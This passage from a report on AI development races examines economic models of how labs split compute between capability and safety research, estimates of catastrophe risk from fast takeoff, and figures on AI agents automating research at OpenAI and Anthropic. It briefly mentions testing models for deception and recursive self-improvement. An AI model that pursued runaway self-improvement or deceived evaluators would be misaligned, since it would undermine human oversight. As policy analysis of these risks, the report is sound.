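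*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as the static game of Armstrong and colleagues with market structure added. Because the game is static, firms cannot watch their rivals and respond. The model also takes a firm's resources as given, so it leaves out the decision to buy more, which is what worries people about real spending.

### When firms choose how much compute to buy

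Jensen and colleagues include this decision by having developers buy their compute at a given price. Performance, p, depends on the compute devoted to it, X_p:

p = B × X_p^β.

Safety, s, depends on the compute devoted to safety, X_s, and on how powerful the system is:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance. The constants A and B measure how productive a developer is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. A developer with safety level s has a probability of s/(1 + s) of not causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

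If a developer doubles its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so quadrupling the compute for either purpose doubles its effect. If θ is 0.5, doubling the compute raises safety from 9 to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90 to 91.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, safety falls to 7.6 and the chance drops to 88.3 percent. The developer doubles its safety compute in both cases, but in the second, the extra safety work doesn't make up for how much harder the system has become to control.

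Developers would also divide their compute differently if its price changed. Jensen and colleagues solve for these choices by computer and find that the same condition decides the result. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper compute has the opposite effect. Two industries with the same number of firms could therefore respond to a chip shortage in opposite ways.

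The values of these exponents are uncertain. Jensen and colleagues found many experiments in which performance grew with compute according to a formula like theirs. They found far less research on safety, mostly on particular benchmarks, and those results may have little bearing on preventing a catastrophe.

The danger also depends on who gets the extra compute and how much they get. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because it encourages the developer to compete harder without giving it a secure lead. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically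 makes AI safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes AI more dangerous. A developer that justifies buying compute by saying it is the responsible one may therefore still be increasing the danger.

### What developers spend on research compute

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the cost of hardware for the largest training run had been about tripling each year. This estimate covers the chips, servers, switches and cables in a single cluster. Clusters then under construction cost around $10 billion, and if the trend continued, there would be a $200 billion cluster by 2030.

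These sums describe what developers could use for one very large run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend little of their research budgets on final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The rest goes on experiments, generated training data and models that are never released.

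| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They compared each Chinese company's spending with the models it released in a period starting and ending three months later, because developers pay for compute before they release the resulting models.

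They then had to estimate what the final runs cost. Epoch AI keeps a database of the number of calculations used to train each model. Dividing this number by the number one chip can do in an hour gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost.

For example, a chip of the kind Denain and Wu assumed can perform at most 989 trillion calculations a second, but much of this capacity sits idle while the chip waits for data. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 calculations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. At 15 percent utilisation and $3 an hour, the same run costs $5.6 million. At 35 percent and $1.50, it costs $1.2 million. Denain and Wu therefore ran 50,000 simulations with different combinations of utilisation and price, and reported the middle of the range.

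The MiniMax figure is the least certain because much of it comes from Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's. The 12 percent figure is probably too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still includes any spending on the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so it leaves out any research on its own machines.

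The shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, well-prepared run because they involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs may account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

Even so, the uncertainty would have to be very large to overturn the main finding. Three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released. Denain and Wu had expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders. That question remains open because MiniMax fits the expectation and Z.ai does not.

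The size of a released model is a poor guide for outsiders trying to judge how hard its developer is racing. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to final training runs. A developer could double its experiments to beat a rival, and its released models might not show the change until much later, if at all.

### What total spending shows

Total spending is even harder to interpret, because a construction budget does not show whether a data centre will serve customers, run experiments or train a model. It therefore does not reveal what Gan calls the research share.

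Judging an industry by its total spending can be badly misleading. In the first table in this section, the industry's resources are the same in every row, from a monopoly to a race among six firms, yet the speed share nearly doubles and the chance of disaster rises with it.

Spending can also rise without any change in research if a company buys chips to serve more customers. The company may be able to use those chips to race later, which its rivals may fear, but buying them is weak evidence that it is racing now.

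When chips are scarce, one company's purchases may also leave less for others. This changes the distribution of compute but not the industry's total. Epoch AI has observed that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which suggests that some of this is happening. In the models above, concentrating compute in a few companies can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how large the gap between the leader and the rest becomes.

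### Do developers spend because of rivals or because of customers?

Some technology executives defend their budgets by saying that investing too little is a greater risk than investing too much. This sounds like an admission that they are racing. A company that builds too much can delay its next order or rent out the surplus, but building too little may let a rival take a lasting lead. A company that reasons this way will spend more when its rivals do, even if nothing has changed for its own customers.

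But a company with no rivals could say the same thing, because data centres take a long time to build and a company that underestimates demand will have to turn customers away. Executives who fear underinvesting may be worried about lost sales, a rival's next model or both, and they rarely say which.

Some evidence suggests that spending follows demand. In 2025 Epoch AI found that revenue had recently been growing at about the same pace as investment in the largest training clusters, and gave this as a reason to expect the investment trend to continue. Its two alternative projections also depended on how much AI seemed likely to earn, and neither required companies to react to one another. In the cautious projection, disappointing progress limited the largest cluster to $30 billion in 2030. In the aggressive one, investors expected trillions of dollars in revenue and paid for a $1 trillion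 cluster.

The link between revenue and spending is weaker evidence for the demand explanation than it seems. Higher revenue also gives a developer the means to race, so the two would rise together in either case. The investment was also for training, and a company does not need a larger training cluster to serve its existing customers. It might need one to keep them from leaving for a better model, in which case demand is hard to distinguish from rivalry.

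Events that affect rivals and customers differently would give better evidence of whether companies buy compute in response to rivals. If a company orders more chips after a rival's announcement, even though its own sales forecasts have not changed, it is probably reacting to the rival. If both companies order more in the same month, they may be responding to the same fall in chip prices or surge in use.

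If one developer had to stop training for six months, a competitor driven by fear of losing could postpone some of its chip purchases. A competitor driven by demand would have no such reason to wait, and might even buy more chips to serve the customers who switched to it. The two explanations imply opposite reactions, so a rival's setback would be a better test than any period when everyone's spending rises.

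How a company uses new chips would also help show whether it bought them to meet demand or to compete with rivals. If it had been rationing access to its models and uses the chips to stop, demand explains the purchase well. If it uses them for experiments while customers still face limits, it has put its next model ahead of paying users. Rivalry is a likely reason, although the company might also expect the next model to earn much more.

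Most of the documents that could settle this question are private: board papers that give the reasons for an order, forecasts from before and after a rival's announcement, and records of how the company used its chips. Stock market listings might make some of this public. Denain and Wu call such listings their best source so far and hope to learn more if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. A prospectus that separated compute spending on research from compute spending on serving customers would be much more informative than one that gave only the total. To show that a purchase was a reaction to a rival, it would also have to include what the company had planned to buy before the rival acted.

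## How much does the share of compute given to capability research matter?

Two developers with equally large data centres can progress at very different speeds if one uses most of its chips to serve customers and the other uses most of them to build its next model. Gan isolates this choice by modelling a race between three labs in which every lab's compute grows at the same fixed rate and each lab decides only what share to use for capability research.

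### From compute to capability

In Gan's notation, the shares for customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s) add up to the whole:

i + x + s = 1.

In Gan's model, racing labs give 50 percent of their compute to capability research. The main version of the model fixes safety's share at 5 percent, so research can take at most 95 percent, and any increase in its share has to come from the compute used to serve customers. Each lab's total compute doubles every six months.

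Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

The term xK is the lab's research compute. Gan sets the exponent ε at 0.5, so a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. The function φ(F) measures how much a model of capability F helps with research. It rises tenfold over the period, so progress accelerates. At full speed, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 months to cover the rest. Gan assumes these values rather than estimating them from data.

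### Why half the research costs only four months

In the model, if a lab cuts the share of its compute given to research from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period grows from 18 to 22.1 months. This is less than the doubling to 36 months that might be expected.

Part of the reason is the exponent. Halving research compute cuts speed to 1/√2, or 71 percent, which by itself would stretch the period to 25.5 months. The rest comes from the growth of compute. A slower lab does more of its work later, when the same share buys many more calculations. Research capacity, the square root of research compute, doubles every 12 months, so the length of the takeoff period, T, satisfies

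2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1),

with x in percent. At x = 25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power 1.84, T is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives from the same equations that a lab starting a year late can follow the full-speed schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because its compute quadruples during that year.

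Changes to the share matter little for speed when the share is already high. One more percentage point saves nearly a month at a share of 7.7 percent, but only about three days at 50 percent. Raising the share from 50 to 95 percent saves 3.4 months.

Under the formula, most of the delay comes in the first half of the climb. A lab with a 25 percent share gets halfway after 18.8 months instead of 15.1, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.1 extra months. The last and most dangerous stretch takes less than two weeks longer.

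### The danger of going fast and the danger of waiting

The hazard at any moment has two sources, reduced by what safety research has learned:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard at capability F, and the second is the step hazard, which grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

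In the racing case, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over 18 months, which implies a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. State and step hazard contribute equally. Three quarters of the total comes from the second half of the capability range, which a racing lab crosses in the last three months.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each level, but it also lengthens the lab's exposure to the risk at each level. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. At a 50 percent share, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 percent a month and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, for a net reduction of about 8.3 percent when calculated from unrounded figures. One month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

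V depends heavily on how well safety research works. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add exposure, V would be negative, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units.

### When does a racing lab stop speeding up?

Each of the three labs has a business worth B at the end of the period, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything. Future money is discounted by 0.25 percent a month. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33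 percent if all three are level.

A lab that is level with its rivals expects to end up with B plus a third of 3B, or 2B. Suppose it speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier.

- It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of winning the prize rises by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. This is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of 2B.
- The hazard on its own path rises by V. Each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so the industry total rises by V/3, and everyone's chance of keeping their business falls by about V/3.

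The lab gains 2.75 percent and loses V/3, so it keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 percent, which makes V equal to 8.25 percent a month. For N labs, a monthly discount rate r, and a prize that makes up a share π of everything the labs could own at the end, the same balance is

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition for racing:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, π is 3B out of 6B, or 0.5, and the total has three parts.

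| Reason to go faster | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Money now is worth more than money later | r | 0.25 |
| Each lab ignores the risk it imposes on the others | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Being early improves the odds of winning the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| **Total** | | **8.25** |

Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together, so no lab's odds change. The rule also accounts for all of the hazard, so only the first row remains, and the labs slow down until V is 0.25 percent. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

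### Racing compared with a common rule

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

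The 37 months come from the formula for T, and the other figures are Gan's.

Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06 percent would by then be 1.7 times the lab's entire starting stock. Gan takes this growth as given, but developers that could use hardly any of their new chips for research might well buy fewer of them.

The common rule also puts nearly all the delay at the beginning. The labs spend about 64 of the 69 months getting halfway and less than 5 on the second half. The chance of catastrophe is low because, by the halfway point, they have done four more years of safety research than racing labs would have. The 6 percent figure therefore depends on lessons from weak systems still protecting people from much stronger ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August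 2026, objects to fixed research shares for this reason, arguing that time is worth more late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

A 69-month delay might not be possible. The same proposals estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Limiting the delay to 12 months leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent, so the common rule provides most of its benefit only if it covers everyone who could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the model and finds that some domestic limits then raise the risk to the world as a whole, even though they make the leader's own development safer.

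The common rule is also the best one for the labs rather than for the public, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits to patients and customers of getting better AI sooner.

### More labs and a sharper contest

With more labs, each one ignores a larger part of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Racing labs | V at which they stop | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
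|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab as much compute as the others have. Gan also shrinks each lab's contribution to the hazard as labs join, so that the table shows only the change in incentives. If each lab's contribution stays fixed, a fourth lab lowers the stopping point from 8.3 to 8.0 percent, and research shares can fall. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tested.

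The research share is very sensitive to κ. If κ is half as large, three labs put 8 percent of their compute into research instead of 50. If it is twice as large, they put in 95 percent and leave nothing for customers. The takeoff period varies much less, from 29.4 months in the first case to 14.6 in the second. An observer who saw only that a lab's research share had risen from 50 to 95 percent would learn a lot about its incentives, but should expect it to finish just a few months sooner.

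### More safety research

Gan also tests what happens if every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The racing labs then raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

Extra safety compute helps less than one might expect, partly because it has diminishing returns in the model. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times as much safety compute therefore produces safety knowledge only 1.6 times as fast.

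The labs also offset some of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept giving 50 percent of their compute to capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But when development is safer, each lab risks less by going faster, so they raise that share to 61 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. In Gan's tests of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

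If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the race gets worse. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent.

### When one lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 percent share on its own, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Most of the drop comes from the restrained lab itself. Even if the rivals did not react, the risk would fall to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of hazard would nearly disappear.

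Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

| Restrained lab's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The lab that slows down by giving only 0.06 percent of its compute to capability research arrives about 49 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. It would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge to go slowly does not last in the model.

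A lab also cannot count on its rivals to slow down at all, because their response to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than 3B and speed up if it is worth less. The prize in Gan's baseline is exactly 3B, so a small cut by one lab has almost no effect on the others.

### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, there would be no race if all the labs published their capability findings immediately. Every lab would then work from the same knowledge, so one lab's research would bring all three equally closer to the finish without improving any lab's odds of winning the prize.

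Publication also makes each lab take account of the whole risk. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but contributes only a third of the industry's hazard. When they share their findings, its research has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. The lab then faces the same trade-off as someone setting a common rule for all labs, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent.

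This result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. If a lab publishes six months late, it has a six-month head start and some of the competition returns. A lab that keeps some of its research secret has the same private reason to hurry as before. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, which this version of the model leaves out. Gan's result is better for explaining why secrecy makes racing worthwhile than for making predictions about existing open releases.

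### Safety audits without a speed limit

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not cover how fast companies may develop AI. Each lab still gains just as much from arriving early, so racing labs keep giving 50 percent of their compute to capability research. Making the commitments legally binding would not change this incentive.

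Audits could still make development safer by getting labs to do more or better safety research. But the effect may be limited, since in the tests of higher safety shares, even a fivefold increase leaves the risk above 50 percent while the labs race.

In Gan's argument, audits only improve safety work. But if an auditor could delay a training run until a lab fixed a problem, the accord would also indirectly slow development. The model does not cover this possibility, and whether it matters depends on what the companies let their auditors do.

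### How much of the race is due to the contest?

The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points (94 percent) that separate the racing condition from the common rule. This figure is largely a result of how Gan tuned the model. Discounting and ignored risk explain only 0.75 points of the 8.25 percent, and Gan chose κ so that the contest would explain the rest. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as prestige or a belief that they are the safest developer, that haste would also be counted as an effect of the contest.

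The calculation does support the narrower conclusion that, if the danger is as great as Gan assumes, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses cannot explain why a lab would put half its compute into research. A lab that does so must have some other incentive to move quickly.

The contest's contribution to the risk of catastrophe is harder to state as one number because it depends on which of two changes comes first. The risk is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

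The answers differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Removing either cause therefore eliminates most of the racing, so it makes little sense to call one of them the real cause. This is fairly good news for policymakers, because in the model, making labs liable for the harm they risk to others would cut the risk by more than half even if the contest for customers and investors continued.

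Changing the assumed research share makes little difference. If Gan assumes that racing labs choose 25 or 75 percent instead of 50, removing the contest first still closes about 90 percent of the gap. The length of the takeoff period matters more. If it is shorter than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50 percent. Published forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, so a period that short is well within the plausible range. If κ stays at 0.075 and the full-speed period is 9 or 12 months, the labs race even harder and give 95 percent of their compute to research.

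### What if the danger is smaller?

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will take off and how hard it will be to control. The model's value for the productivity of safety research also comes from that example, in which the group guessed that a good regulatory regime could reduce the risk to about 40 percent.

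These inputs matter most in the model. V shrinks in proportion to the total hazard, so when development is less dangerous, there is less reason to slow down and even a common rule allows more research.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | V at a 50% research share | Research share under a common rule | Takeoff period under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% a month | 0.06% | 69 months |
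| 25% | 1.7% a month | 0.72% | 48 months |
| 5% | 0.31% a month | about 24% | about 22 months |

Gan reports the shares in the first two rows. The 48 months and the last two entries for the 5 percent case follow from the same equations. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5 percent, a common rule would add only about four months to the 18. Someone who puts the chance that low can accept the entire model and still think racing does little harm.

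In the 25 percent case, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 20 percent. Below about 12 percent, the contest isn't needed to explain a research share of one half, because discounting and ignored risk are enough to push labs past that share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The comparable figure should be higher, because those surveys did not assume a full-speed takeoff, which is more dangerous than the average future, but it might still be far below 75 percent.

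The model assumes that every lab knows exactly how large the danger is. But a lab whose leaders believed the risk was 5 percent would choose a high research share even if the true risk were 75 percent and it gained nothing by being early. An outsider who saw that share could wrongly conclude that the lab was racing, when its leaders were just optimistic about the risk.

### The missing customers

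In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from compute that serves customers, so a lab that cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent frees about half its chips but gains no income from them. Counting that income would give labs a reason to do less research, but better AI models also bring in more revenue, which is a reason to do more. Gan's model cannot show which effect is larger.

The omission also means that Gan's method of choosing κ counts research as racing even if labs do it because better models sell for more, rather than because of rivals.

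Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds customers to the model, but includes only one lab, without rivals. The paper also provides a rough check on the assumed shares. At least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending for 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts, compared with 55 percent in the race. Some of that money may go to safety or internal use rather than capability research, but a research share of one half does not look too high.

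It is less clear how easily a lab can change its share. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use, but also warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If chips built for training cannot easily be used to serve customers, a lab gives up little revenue by keeping them on research, so a high research share is weaker evidence that the lab is trying to beat a rival.

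## Which kinds of research speed up a race?

One developer's research can speed up a rival in two ways. The rival may race, meaning it hurries because it fears losing. It may also learn something useful from the research and advance faster with no extra effort, which is not in itself racing. The size of each effect depends on the kind of research.

| Kind of research | Example | Main effect on rivals |
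|---|---|---|
| Makes models more capable | A better training method | Rivals fall behind and try to copy it |
| Automates AI research | Agents that write code and run experiments | Later advances come sooner, so falling behind costs more |
| Makes models both safer and more useful | Training on human feedback | A better product wins customers, and rivals try to match it |
| Makes models safer with little effect on capability | Testing a finished model for deception | Little direct pressure, though lower danger may encourage everyone to speed up |

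### Making models more capable

A breakthrough can affect rivals before they know how it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one developer's success persuades others that a goal is within reach. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

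Reasoning models may also have sped up the whole industry. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The timing suggests a link, but developers were also buying much more compute in those years.

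Copying speeds up followers, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for having ten times less compute. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead.

Research that makes training cheaper can bring in new competitors. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the best performance available. Suppose a new method halves the compute that every model requires. A company with half the compute needed for today's best model can now train it, but the leader can train a model that would previously have taken twice its compute. There are then more competitors, but the leader may be as far ahead as before.

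### Automating AI research

A tool that automates research differs from a better training method because it speeds up every advance that follows. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B when it builds an agent that doubles the speed of its research. B builds a similar agent three months later. In those three months, A does work that would have taken six months at the old speed, so its lead in capability doubles, even though B still reaches each level three months after A. If customers compare the models on sale at the same time, B now has more reason to hurry.

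Developers with more compute can also run more copies of their best models as researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It also thought that within a few years they could widen the capability gap between developers even if the compute gap stayed the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on automation in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI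 charges customers.

Anthropic built an index from internal work records, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to level AL4, where AI does most of a task from only general instructions, with a person overseeing it. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

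These figures can't show which company is further ahead because they measure different things. OpenAI's 3.1 measures how long agents run, so an agent that spent a day on a failed experiment would still raise it. Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, and "research intern" describes a level of ability. Both companies also measured their own progress. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

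The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of the speed of progress. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that having AI changes what work a company does. If researchers use agents to run hundreds of minor experiments they would once have skipped, AI's share rises but progress hardly changes. Progress could speed up a lot, with little change in AI's share, if agents take over one small task that was holding up everything else.

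### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a more capable AI, which then helps build the next one. Whether this produces ever faster progress depends on how quickly research becomes harder.

Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each new generation requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. If each makes research only 1.2 times as fast, they take 15 and 18.75 months. Automation helps in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the amount of research required. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published the real ones.

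OpenAI's data give some reasons to doubt that a self-sustaining speed-up has begun. Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and thinks compute may become one too. If agents did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster.

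Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through higher staff productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Ten times a fourfold gain would be like every employee working 40 times faster, and Redwood guesses that five times faster would be enough to double progress. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its progress, so either the staff had gained much less than fourfold or Anthropic was underestimating how much such a gain would speed up progress.

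METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. METR considered a staff survey on the benefits of AI to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. These criticisms leave open the possibility of a runaway speed-up, but they are not evidence of one.

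AI may also lack the judgement to choose good research problems. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce this ability. But major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well. Automation could therefore speed up a race for years even if it produced no original ideas.

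Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence for automation is much stronger than the evidence for how far it speeds up capabilities. But a rival may not wait for better evidence. If its directors believe the leader is about to gain a permanent lead, they have a reason to hurry even if they are wrong.

### Can automation speed up safety research too?

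Automation might reduce the danger if it sped up safety research as much as capability research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents had about ten times as much working time, if each person worked 40 hours, but they were cheap at around $22 an hour. The problem had a clear numerical score, which many safety problems lack.

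*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two possible futures. In one, AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030, but research on alignment (making AI follow human intentions and values) speeds up only in 2032 because it needs new concepts and gets little clear feedback. In the other, AI solves major safety problems in 2030 while capability progress still depends mostly on buying more compute. OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment, but says it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

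In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute and about 12 percent of the compute for research carried out by AI, according to company figures reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety had a larger share of the automated research, but capability work still used most of the compute in both categories.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

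Some safety research makes a model do what its users want, which also makes it easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula, from about 900 such comparisons.

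The argument that this work made the AI race worse has four premises:

1. Human feedback made models more useful.
2. The more useful models made rivals develop AI faster.
3. Without safety researchers, the technique would have arrived much later.
4. The lost time did more harm than the technique did good.

There is good evidence that training with human feedback made models more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and it lowered scores on some standard tests.

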